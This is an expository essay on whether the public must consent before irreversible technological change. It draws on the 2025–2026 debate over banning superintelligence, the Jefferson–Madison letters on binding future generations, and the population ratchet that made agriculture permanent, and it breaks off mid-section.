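# Past irreversible technological transitions that no public ever consented to

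## The demand for prior consent, and what "irreversible" and "consent" mean

An irreversible technological transition is a change in how people live that later generations cannot undo without sacrifices they could not bear, even if most of them wanted to. Agriculture, industrialization, the burning of fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and the internet are five well-known examples. All changed living conditions for people not yet born, and no public agreed to any of them in advance. In late 2025, whether a public should have to agree beforehand became a subject of political debate over superintelligence, a still-unbuilt AI system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

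### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy ...". The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures shortly after publication. The institute's tally has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama.

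The sentence leaves much open. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Thezvi, who also signed, reads it narrowly, as saying that nobody should be free under present conditions to take an action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence, and that ordinary AI development can go on. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected that any workable version would look far less attractive, because somebody would have to enforce it worldwide. He also said that he would have kept quiet about a plain "we shouldn't do this ever", but the "until" troubled him because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had settled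 how to define "child" or "labor".

Most of that quarrel concerned safety rather than public buy-in, though buy-in is the vaguer of the two conditions. In office usage, buy-in is the support a manager seeks from staff once a decision is more or less made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in all areas), because otherwise people would be angry and would not let the company build it. A successful sales campaign would produce a kind of buy-in, but not obviously consent.

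### What the polls measure

The institute released a poll of Americans along with the statement. According to the press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's site now dates to March 2026, 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The release omits the wording of the questions and the number of respondents, and wording matters a lot when most respondents have probably given the subject little thought.

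It isn't clear that the 64% and the 5% are two sides of a vote, as supporters like to present them. A respondent could dislike unregulated development and still be content for a well-regulated company to build superintelligence. Tegmark went further when he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

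The 64% figure also applies only to the safety condition. None of the published figures shows how many Americans think the public must agree first, or what they would count as agreement. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, put the complaint about consent more directly than the statement does: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He added that the institute had asked, but it asked only a sample of people in one country, who could not have stopped anything by answering no. Polling of this kind could never have supplied consent, though it is decent evidence that consent is missing.

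Later polling still doesn't show what Americans want done about superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, the research center NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago, in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impacts, up from 41% a year before. Unease about the industry has risen, but these figures cover only its environmental impacts.

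### The bills of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British House of Commons. The nonprofit ControlAI drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by ControlAI's founder, Miotti, describes the bill as the first anywhere to prohibit superintelligence.

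The draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* that ControlAI circulated before the bill's introduction defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can displace, subvert or neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition involves no comparison with human intelligence. Anyone who intentionally works toward such a system, or works with reckless disregard of the risk of producing one, would commit an offence. An individual would face up to life imprisonment, and a company a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. The draft would also outlaw some intermediate steps, above all the automation of AI research by AI systems, and would require ministers to pursue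 an international prohibition.

Sobel's bill will probably not become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills, which individual legislators bring forward without the government, very rarely pass. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). On the day the bill was introduced, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers had left room for narrower measures on national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives 13 November 2026 as the date of the second reading, when the Commons would first debate the bill's principle. Sobel claims only that the bill will force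 the government to reckon with the threat.

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, lists a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has written safety rules, prison terms of up to 20 years, and a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

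Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is a much lower threshold than "outperform all humans on essentially all tasks", and some existing systems arguably meet it already. By 23 September the sponsors were instead describing systems superior to humans in most domains, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Sanders told reporters that he plans to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders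 claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

Both bills depart from the statement. Its signatories asked for a prohibition that public agreement could help to end. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent one, and the part of ControlAI's draft that creates the prohibition sets no condition for lifting it. Yet Sanders justified his bill in the language of consent: "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." A permanent ban seems to conflict with that aim. The best reply on his behalf is that a later legislature could repeal it. Americans could change their minds in 2040 if Congress prohibits superintelligence in 2027, but they may not be able to if a company builds it that year.

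Critics of the demand cite earlier technologies. One reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to automobiles and cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. If agriculture, industry, fossil fuels, nuclear weapons and the internet all arrived without anyone's prior agreement, the demand sets a standard for superintelligence that humanity has never applied to anything else.

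That argument from precedent depends on describing the precedents accurately, and "irreversible" and "consent" can each mean several things.

### Four kinds of irreversibility

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, ended a commentary on superintelligence by warning that the chance to avoid engineering our own extinction "will not be offered to us a second time" (Browne, 2026). Extinction is the limiting case of irreversible change, in which no later people exist to regret it. Later generations have been able to reverse some parts of past transitions but not others, so it helps to consider separately the practice, its physical effects, the knowledge behind it, and the people and institutions that have come to depend on it.

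Leaded petrol shows that a practice can be reversed while its physical effects and the knowledge behind it remain. American oil companies began selling it in 1923 because the lead stopped engines from knocking, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Lead from exhausts still lies in the soil along old roads, and the harm it did to children's development cannot be undone. Any competent chemist can still look up how to make the additive, but almost nobody has a reason to. Such knowledge becomes a serious obstacle to reversal when somebody has a strong motive to use it, as with the design of a nuclear weapon.

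A practice can also become irreversible because *people and institutions depend on it*. Refiners and carmakers depended on leaded petrol, but engineers found substitutes, and drivers hardly noticed the change. Farming has no such substitute. If all eight billion people switched to hunting and gathering tomorrow, most would starve, even though no law forbids it and some of the skills are on record. This kind of irreversibility deserves the most attention, because it can grow without any physical damage and without anyone intending it. Economists use the term lock-in for the process by which a practice becomes harder to abandon the longer and more widely people follow it.

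Because the definition includes cost, irreversibility is partly a matter of degree and depends partly on whose costs one counts. A rich country may be able to give up a practice that a poor one cannot afford to give up. Saying "we could go back if we wanted to" is therefore rarely enough without also saying what going back would cost and who would pay.

### Four conditions of consent

Consent is agreement that is informed, voluntary, given by those affected, and given when refusal would still make a difference. For example, a patient's signature counts as consent to a knee operation only if the surgeon has explained the procedure and its main risks, nobody has threatened or deceived the patient, the knee is the patient's own, and the surgeon would not operate if the patient refused. Each of these conditions is harder to meet for a technology than for a knee operation.

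*Information.* To consent to a technology, a public needs to know what kind of thing it is agreeing to, which serious risks experts already recognize, and how much those experts don't know. It doesn't need to foresee everything the technology will bring, just as a patient doesn't need to understand surgery as well as the surgeon does. The scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for would provide some of this information, which a public would lack if it agreed before experts had any shared view.

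*Voluntariness.* Force and fraud clearly undermine voluntary consent, but the effect of competitive pressure is less obvious. A shopkeeper who starts taking card payments because every rival does has made a choice, but only among options that other people's choices had already narrowed. Governments in an arms race are in a similar position. Philosophers disagree about how much of this pressure is compatible with consent. Ruling out all of it would be too strict, because almost nobody would then count as having consented to a job.

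Patients consent for themselves, and anyone who proposes to remake the conditions of life likewise has to ask the people whose lives will change. For a global technology, these include foreigners with no vote in the country that builds it and people who have not been born. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), Sobel writes of a debt to present voters "and those to come". Nobody can consult future people, so at most a trustee can decide on their behalf and must answer for their interests. Thomas Jefferson raised the question of whether any living person may hold such power over them in 1789, when he asked whether one generation may bind the next.

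Consent requires *a real option to refuse*, because agreement means little when the thing will happen whatever the answer. This condition ties consent to irreversibility, since each kind of lock-in makes a later refusal less effective. It is also the condition most clearly missing when people answer an opinion poll.

Read literally, these conditions would let one person block any technology that affects everyone, as well as most roads. Political communities avoid this problem through authorization, in which a body entitled to decide for a public makes a decision that binds even the members who disagree. In Sweden, for example, about 83% of voters chose in a 1955 referendum to keep driving on the left. Parliament resolved in 1963 to switch anyway, and on 3 September 1967 the entire country moved to the right. Most of those who had voted against the switch had not consented to it, and one can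 argue that Parliament should have listened to them. But a body they had elected made the decision openly, and they could vote its members out.

The demand for prior consent, in any version worth discussing, is a demand for consent or authorization before the irreversible step. It requires a real decision by somebody with a right to make it, but not unanimity. Two weaker things are often mistaken for such a decision.

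Acquiescence is going along with a change without having had a real chance to refuse it. For example, a man might download his bank's phone app because the bank has closed its branch and moved everything to the app. If the bank then reported that customers had embraced mobile banking, it would be misdescribing him. People most often cite high rates of use as evidence that the public accepts a technology, but those rates don't distinguish people who wanted it from people who had no alternative.

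Later ratification is approval after the event by people who already live with the result. Suppose that parents move their children to another country without asking them, and that twenty years later the children say they are glad. Their approval is sincere and surely counts for something in judging whether the move turned out well, but it doesn't show that anyone asked them. Unlike the bank customer, they also have friends, a language and tastes that came from the decision they are judging. If the family had stayed, the children might have grown up just as glad of that. Approval of agriculture has a similar problem, since nearly everyone alive would ratify it but also exists because of it.

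### Collingridge's dilemma

If authorization has to come before the point of no return, someone must decide when to ask for it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why there may be no good time. While a technology is young, people can easily redesign or abandon it, because few have invested in it and nobody depends on it. But nobody knows yet what its social effects will be, so there is little basis for deciding what to change. By the time those effects are plain, firms have built factories around the technology, workers have trained for it, and other technologies rely on it, so changing course is slow and expensive.

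Two of the four conditions for consent, good information and a real option to refuse, tend to hold at different times. A public asked early can still refuse but is poorly informed, and by the time it is well informed, refusing has little effect. On this account, there may be no time when consent can be both well informed and prior.

The Collingridge dilemma describes a tendency, and it has exceptions on both sides. The physician Alice Hamilton warned about the danger of leaded petrol at a United States government conference in 1925, two years after sales began, when refusing it would have been easy. Governments and companies had information and did not act on it. Regulators did eventually remove the lead, long after the whole industry had come to rely on it. Anyone applying the dilemma to a technology therefore has to establish what people could have known at the time and how hard it would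 have been to stop, because what later looks like unavoidable ignorance is sometimes a warning that people in power ignored.

Collingridge still thought control was possible. Since people must often decide in ignorance, he argued, they should rely less on prediction and prefer decisions they can correct, whose errors show up quickly and are easy to fix. This advice works badly for any technology whose first serious error might be impossible to correct, and those who want to prohibit superintelligence believe it is such a technology.

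### Five cases and what each one tests

Consent requires a live option to refuse, and it is unclear whether people had one with agriculture. Farming spread over so many generations that probably no community ever faced a choice between farming forever and not farming, and without such a decision it is hard to say what anyone could have refused. Industrialization did involve decisions, and Britain had a parliament at the time, but most of the workers whose trades the machines destroyed could not vote for it. The question there is whether the right people had a say. With fossil fuels, the missing condition was information, at least at first, because those who first burned coal to drive engines could not have known what the carbon dioxide would do to the climate.

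Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for consent understood as authorization. A small group of officials decided to build them, with a fair idea of what they were making, and kept the project secret from the public in whose name they acted. The internet is the hardest case for anyone who thinks consent is simply a matter of individual choice. Most people went online willingly, one at a time, so their consent looks voluntary. But nobody ever asked them whether they accepted the combined result of those choices, a society in which staying offline is a serious handicap.

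## Whether one generation may bind the next

In all five cases, most of the people affected had not been born when the change began. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued in two letters of 1789 and 1790 over whether the living may bind people not yet born, and writers on the question still use most of their arguments.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson was the American minister in Paris when the United States adopted its Constitution. According to *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner, 2025), he discussed the document there in 1788 with Lafayette and Thomas Paine and afterwards wondered how long it should last. In a letter of 6 September 1789 to Madison, by then a member of Congress, he asked more broadly whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it has none (*Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*).

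Jefferson starts from a premise he calls self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living" and the dead have no powers or rights over it. Usufruct is the legal right to use something and keep what it yields without damaging it or using it up. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may sell the apples but may not fell the trees. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, calls the premise a cliché by Jefferson's day, since John Locke and Algernon Sidney had used it a century earlier against Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy.

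Jefferson begins with a single landowner. When the man dies, his land reverts to society, and his son inherits it, or owes his father's debts, only if the law says so. If a man had a natural right to charge his land with debts forever, he could use up several generations' harvests in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson then argues that a whole generation can't have a right that each of its members lacks. If anything, its position is weaker, because a society can order an heir to pay his father's creditors, but no authority over two generations can order one to pay the other's debts, so he compares them to two independent nations.

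To work out how long a generation lasts, Jefferson first imagined one whose members all turned 21 on the same day and all died 34 years later. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real people are born and die every day, he then replaced the shared date of death with the date by which half the adults alive at the time of the loan would have died. To find that date, he used a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

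In a population of constant size, 19 years is also the point at which adults who had no chance to vote on the loan begin to outnumber those who did. So the rule is a kind of majority rule across time, and like ordinary majority rule it binds many people without their agreement. In Jefferson's model society, about 18,675 people come of age every year, and those who come of age a year after the loan inherit a debt with 18 years to run.

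Jefferson imagines that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest equalled the whole net produce of French land, and asks whether the French must now hand over their country to the Genoese. He also imagines that Louis XV's generation had borrowed to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying nothing for 19 years and promising the lenders 12⅝% a year for ever after. That rate is roughly what 5% becomes if the unpaid interest compounds for 19 years, so the lenders would be asking only the ordinary price of waiting. Jefferson still thinks the next generation owes them nothing. He applies the same rule to laws and constitutions, which he says expire after 19 years. To enforce one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

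A thousand-year commitment would span about 53 of Jefferson's 19-year terms. Its makers could bind themselves for the first term, but everyone after that would be free of it. For a 999-year lease, which English landowners have often granted, this is drastic but workable, because a later parliament could cancel the lease. But if a factory leaves waste in the ground that makes a town's well water undrinkable for a thousand years, a later parliament could not clean the water by declaring the contamination void. Jefferson's remedy works on debts, laws and privileges, which last only because living people keep enforcing them. It cannot undo physical damage or free a population from an inherited practice it would starve without.

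Jefferson's premise is more useful in such cases than his remedy. Someone who holds land in usufruct may not ruin it, so a generation that can't give its successors a way out of a harmful commitment shouldn't make the commitment. *Generational Debt*, from the museum at Jefferson's house, Monticello, draws a similar limit from the premise, that no generation may take more from the earth than its fair share for one lifetime. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Sloan's description of this as "a universal and perpetual entail". An entail kept an estate in one family by letting each heir live off it but not sell or strip it. Jefferson might have disliked the comparison, since he had drafted the law that abolished entails in Virginia.

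A ban on every change that later generations cannot reverse would also rule out good changes. In 1612 Dutch engineers finished draining the Beemster, a lake north of Amsterdam. People have farmed its bed ever since, and few of them have wanted the lake restored.

### Madison's reply

Madison answered on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He called the idea a great one but argued that it would not work in practical politics. A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each expiry would give factions an occasion to form and might leave the country without a government. If ordinary laws lapsed too, so would most property rights. Property would lose value as the date approached, shrewd people would profit at everyone else's expense, and those who had gained from the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones.

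These objections concern consequences, but Madison attacked the theory itself when he discussed commitments that a legislature cannot revoke at will, such as public debts. He argued that if nature gave the earth to the living, it gave them only the earth in its natural state. The living also use improvements that the dead made, and whoever benefits from them takes on an obligation. Some debts even serve posterity more than the people who incur them. Madison's examples were the cost of repelling an invasion, which would otherwise harm many generations, and the existing debt of the United States. Paying these off fairly might take longer than 19 years. He asked only that the dead not charge the living more than they had given them.

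Madison's argument that people owe something for the improvements they inherit works well for the Beemster, but many large changes bring benefits and harms together. The Aswan High Dam, which Egypt completed in 1970, ended the Nile's destructive floods and supplied electricity and year-round irrigation. It also flooded the homeland of about 100,000 Nubians in Egypt and Sudan, and it traps the silt that used to renew the fields downstream. On Madison's view, a woman born in Cairo in 2000 probably owes the dam's builders something. It is much less clear what the grandchild of a displaced Nubian family owes them, even if the total benefits far exceed the total harms, because most of the benefits went to other people. A national debt avoids some of this difficulty because its benefits and burdens are both in money and the government can spread the burden through taxes, which it can't do with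 the loss of a homeland.

Madison's argument also concerns what heirs owe, not what their ancestors had a right to do. A man who comes home to find that his neighbor has put a new roof on his house may owe something for the tiles, but he never agreed to the work, and he can complain if the roof leaks. So the benefit argument can justify a mixed change when the harms are modest and fall on people who share in the gains, but it gets weaker as the harms become severe or fall on others. Madison remarked that few of the burdens nations had placed on their descendants would pass this test.

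### Tacit assent and the sleeping passenger

For constitutions and ordinary laws, Madison relied on tacit assent, the inference that people accept an established law if they do not object to it. He thought political society would collapse without this assumption. He argued that 51 people have no natural right to command the other 49, so majority rule must rest on an agreement that everybody originally accepted. People born later never accepted it, so if their silence cannot count as assent, either each of them must agree expressly on reaching adulthood or the whole society must vote unanimously on every law again.

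David Hume had already attacked this inference in 1748. In *Of the Original Contract*, he asks whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages really chooses to stay in his country. He answers that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Silence can imply consent only when a person believes that the matter depends on his choice. The clearest case of such consent Hume can find is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

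Locke had tried to meet the difficulty by pointing to inheritance. In the passage reprinted in Broadview Press's *Wills and Primogeniture*, he denies that a father's agreement binds his children, but he holds that an heir who takes land under a government voluntarily submits to that government. This argument works tolerably well for a son who could turn down the estate, but not for Hume's peasant, who has no estate to inherit. A worldwide change makes the difficulty greater, because a person can sometimes escape his country's laws by emigrating but can't escape the change that way.

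Irreversible changes create a further problem for Madison. He infers assent from the absence of "positive dissent", which makes sense for a law that dissenters could campaign to repeal. When nobody can undo a change, silence and protest have the same result, so silence is very poor evidence of what people think. Conner sees Madison's hopes fulfilled in the long life of the American Constitution. It has lasted twelve times as long as Jefferson's term, but it could have done so whether the public endorsed it or merely put up with it.

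Hume would have disagreed with Jefferson. He considered the same imaginary case, in which a whole generation leaves at once and another replaces it, "as is the case with silk-worms and butterflies", and agreed that the newcomers could then choose their own government. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought the young must mostly conform to the government they find. He called consent the best foundation for government but thought it had almost never existed, so he concluded that governments must also have some other foundation.

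If Hume is right, Madison could have dropped the claim that descendants silently agree and argued instead that they should support useful institutions whether or not they agreed. That is a respectable view of government, and it may also be a good reason to keep a technology people already depend on, but it doesn't show that whoever introduced the technology had a right to do so.

### Why the unborn cannot consent

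The unborn cannot consent, even tacitly, because nobody can inform them or hear them refuse. Who they will be also often depends on the choice itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* adds that the imbalance of power is permanent. Living people can shape the circumstances and even the desires of their remote descendants, who can do nothing to make the living better or worse off in return.

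Some philosophers hold the "will theory", under which only someone able to exercise a right can have it, and conclude that future people have no rights against the living. The rival "interest theory" says that a right protects an interest, whether or not its holder can demand that protection. People in 2200 will certainly have an interest in drinkable water, and people alive now can harm that interest. Hubin proposes in *Justice and Future Generations* that the living may have duties of justice that concern future people but are not owed to them. The interest theory seems more plausible, since newborn babies have rights and can't exercise them either. In any case, people who cannot consent still have a claim to decent treatment.

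Requiring actual consent from future people would forbid both making any lasting change and leaving things alone, since they wouldn't have agreed to either. Anyone who demands prior consent must therefore mean the consent or authorization of the living, along with some protection for later generations.

Doctors face a milder version of this problem when a patient arrives unconscious. They can ask what the patient would have wanted, let a guardian decide, or do only what cannot wait until he wakes up. Political philosophers have proposed something similar to each of these for future generations.

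### Hypothetical consent

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, asks what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which generation they belong to or whether their society is poor or rich, agricultural or industrial. They do know that they are all contemporaries, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations, since earlier ones have already either saved for them or not. To prevent this, Rawls assumes that they care about their nearer descendants and requires them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later dropped the assumption about descendants and relied on the requirement alone.

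Rawls's just savings principle requires each generation to preserve the just institutions it has inherited and pass on a fair equivalent of the capital it received, which includes knowledge, culture and skills as well as factories. Poor generations save at a lower rate than richer ones. Once just institutions are secure, the required net saving falls to zero. Rawls accepts that generations could never vote on this, but he says all of them are "virtually represented", because people in his imagined position would choose the same principle whichever generation they belonged to.

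Rawls was writing about saving, so his principle has to be extended to cover a technology. It gives fairly clear guidance against seriously risking just institutions for more wealth. Rawls thinks the purpose of saving is to secure those institutions, and that great wealth beyond that point is unnecessary and probably a hindrance, so people who might belong to any generation would have little reason to take that gamble. The principle gives much less guidance on less extreme choices, and Rawls himself doubts that anyone can state a precise rate of saving.

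The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, nobody may take it from him for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. The problem is more serious for the unborn. An unconscious patient's family may know what he thought, but future people have no opinions yet, and the technology in question will help form the ones they acquire. Living people have to answer on their behalf, and may well give the answer that suits themselves. Rawls offers a good way to test whether a policy is fair to later people, but a policy that passes the test still lacks their consent.

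### Trusteeship

Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, published nine months after Madison's letter, is the classic statement of trusteeship for later generations. Burke describes the state as a partnership that includes the dead and the unborn, because no single generation can achieve its purposes. He accused the French revolutionaries of behaving like tenants for life who lay waste to an estate, and *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* notes that he and Jefferson both drew on the law of entailed land. Both seem to have taken posterity's interests seriously, but Burke used the comparison to defend inherited institutions, while Jefferson used his principle to argue that France could abolish hereditary offices and feudal privileges.

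Several countries have created an office to represent future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how well they consider long-term effects and makes recommendations, but cannot veto a decision. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact. It is hard to know how much her opposition influenced the decision.

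Accountability is the weak point of all such offices. A child whose trustee squanders her inheritance can sue when she grows up, but future people cannot sue or dismiss a commissioner who neglects them. The commissioner depends on ministers and legislators who answer to present voters, the same people whose short-sightedness the office exists to correct. The living can also get rid of a commissioner who becomes inconvenient. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001, with the right to examine bills and ask for time to do so, but did not appoint a second commissioner when the first one's term ended in 2006. Such an office is probably still better than nothing, because it gives somebody the job of raising the interests of future people.

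### Leaving successors able to decide again

The remaining approach is to avoid deciding for later people wherever possible. Germany's constitutional court reasoned partly in this way in 2021, when it held that weak climate targets would unfairly restrict people's freedom after 2030. Jefferson's limit on debts and laws has the same aim. To the objection that successors are already free to repeal whatever they dislike, he answered that a power of repeal "is not an equivalent", because the people cannot assemble themselves, their representation is unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions can block a change that most people want. An expiry date shifts the work from a law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who must renew it.

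Madison pointed out that the obstacles to repealing a law would also hinder its renewal. Whether it is safer for a law to expire automatically or to stand until repealed depends on what happens if nobody manages to act. An accidental lapse in property law might cause chaos, but if a license for a new pesticide lapsed, farmers would go back to last year's methods. Automatic expiry is therefore most useful before people depend on the thing that would expire.

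One difficulty with this approach is that every course of action, including doing nothing, closes some options. A generation that fails to record a dying language deprives its successors of it, just as one that floods a valley deprives them of the valley. A generation that leaves a choice open also cannot make the next one do the same. If the next generation takes the irreversible step, the one after it has no more say than if its grandparents had taken it. A sensible response is to first protect what people need to decide anything at all, such as their survival, reliable knowledge and a government they can replace. This still assumes that somebody notices when an option is about to close, and probably nobody did when people took up farming.

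## How agriculture became permanent without a decision

About 12,000 years ago, nearly everyone lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. By 2,000 years ago, most people lived by farming. No council, ruler or generation chose that outcome, so agriculture is a useful test of whether asking for consent makes sense when nobody made a decision.

### Many slow beginnings

Farming began independently at least 6 to 10 times, according to *Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024), or at least 11 times, according to *Let's go fishing* (2021). The first farmers of China, Mexico and New Guinea knew nothing of one another. Even within the Fertile Crescent, the arc of land from the Jordan valley to western Iran, archaeologists no longer think that farming spread from one core area, according to *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture* (2015).

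In most of these places the change was slow. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) traces it in the Levant, at the western end of the Crescent. Hunter-gatherers were already using wild grain there 20,000 years ago. They cultivated cereals more intensively from about 13,000 years ago and had permanent villages with grain stores by 11,000 years ago, but hunting and gathering still mattered 2,000 years later. In China, domesticating rice may have taken as long as 5,000 years.

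Much of the shift to farming could have happened without anyone intending it. The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter their seed, but a few mutant plants keep theirs. People who cut ripe stalks and carried them home would have brought back a higher proportion of mutants than grew in the wild, and when they sowed part of the harvest, the mutants became more common. Eventually the wheat could no longer spread without human help. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication*, describes the change as a series of small steps, each giving people slightly more control over their food. Cultivating plants that were still wild may alone have lasted thousands of years, according to *Human-Plant Coevolution* (2022).

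Some botanists reject this account. The case for slow, partly unconscious domestication rests on the proportions of shattering and non-shattering ears at old sites and on the gradual increase in seed size, and *When half is more than the whole* (2022) disputes both lines of evidence. Bigger seeds, for example, may only show that farmers kept improving a crop they had already domesticated. Experiments also suggest that people could have fully domesticated a wild cereal in fewer than ten human generations. If the critics are right, a few people may have decided at the start to breed wheat, but they would have been choosing a better plant and could not have known that billions of people would one day starve without it.

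### The population ratchet

Lenton and Scheffer call the process that made farming permanent a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. The process locked farming in through population size.

The process starts with food that people can store. A family with a year's grain in a pit has a reason to stay near it, and staying put makes children easier to raise. A mother who moves camp every few weeks has to carry any child too young to walk far, so she does better to wait several years between births. A mother in a village can have her next baby sooner, and her older children can weed, herd and scare off birds. Settled life probably also killed more infants, through disease and poor nutrition, but *The origins of agriculture* (1991) argues that shorter gaps between births more than made up for those deaths.

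As the village grows, its people use up the nearby game and wild plants and clear woodland for fields. Foraging then yields less per hour of work, so they farm more, which feeds more people. More people also come up with more improvements, such as irrigation and manuring, which raise farm yields.

The shift to farming is reversible at first. If the population falls or the game recovers, people can plant less and gather more. It becomes irreversible once there are more people than the surrounding country could feed by foraging. After that, if a village gives up its fields, some of its members must starve or move onto other people's land.

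Population growth too slow for anyone to notice is enough to make farming permanent. If a population of N₀ people grows at a constant rate r, its size after t years is N(t) = N₀e^(rt). Suppose that 200 people live in a valley whose wild food can support exactly 200, and that farming lets them grow by 0.1% a year, which at first is one extra person every five years. After a century there are 221 of them, and they could still go back to foraging if 21 moved elsewhere. Their number doubles after (ln 2)/0.001, or about 690 years, and grows tenfold after (ln 10)/0.001, or about 2,300. By then wild food could feed only a tenth of the 2,000 people in the valley, even if farming had not damaged it. Each extra person makes returning to foraging only slightly harder, so there is no single year in which they clearly lose that option.

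Real populations did not grow this smoothly. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) argue that archaeological evidence is too coarse to capture the growth rates anthropologists have observed among recent foragers, so a very low long-run average may hide booms and crashes. During a boom with 1% annual growth, the valley's population would have reached 2,000 in about 230 years, and an old woman could have seen it double in her lifetime.

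A tenfold difference between the population densities that farming and foraging can support is, if anything, a low estimate. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* (2019) gives estimates of 0.001 to 0.002 people per square kilometre for foragers in prehistoric northern Europe. At the high end, *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* (2021) gives a modelled maximum of 0.55 to 0.57 for Sahul, the ice-age landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea. England at the time of the 1086 Domesday survey probably had 1.5 to 2 million people, or roughly 12 to 15 per square kilometre, and nearly all of them lived off farming. Medieval farmers had ploughs and oxen that the first farmers lacked, but the comparison gives some idea of how far the population eventually grew beyond what foraging could support.

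### Whether the first farmers were better off

Most of the evidence suggests that farming made people's lives worse, although it is less conclusive than popular accounts of farming as a historic mistake imply. If farming had clearly improved their lives, its spread would look like evidence that they welcomed it, and one could argue that they would have agreed to it if asked.

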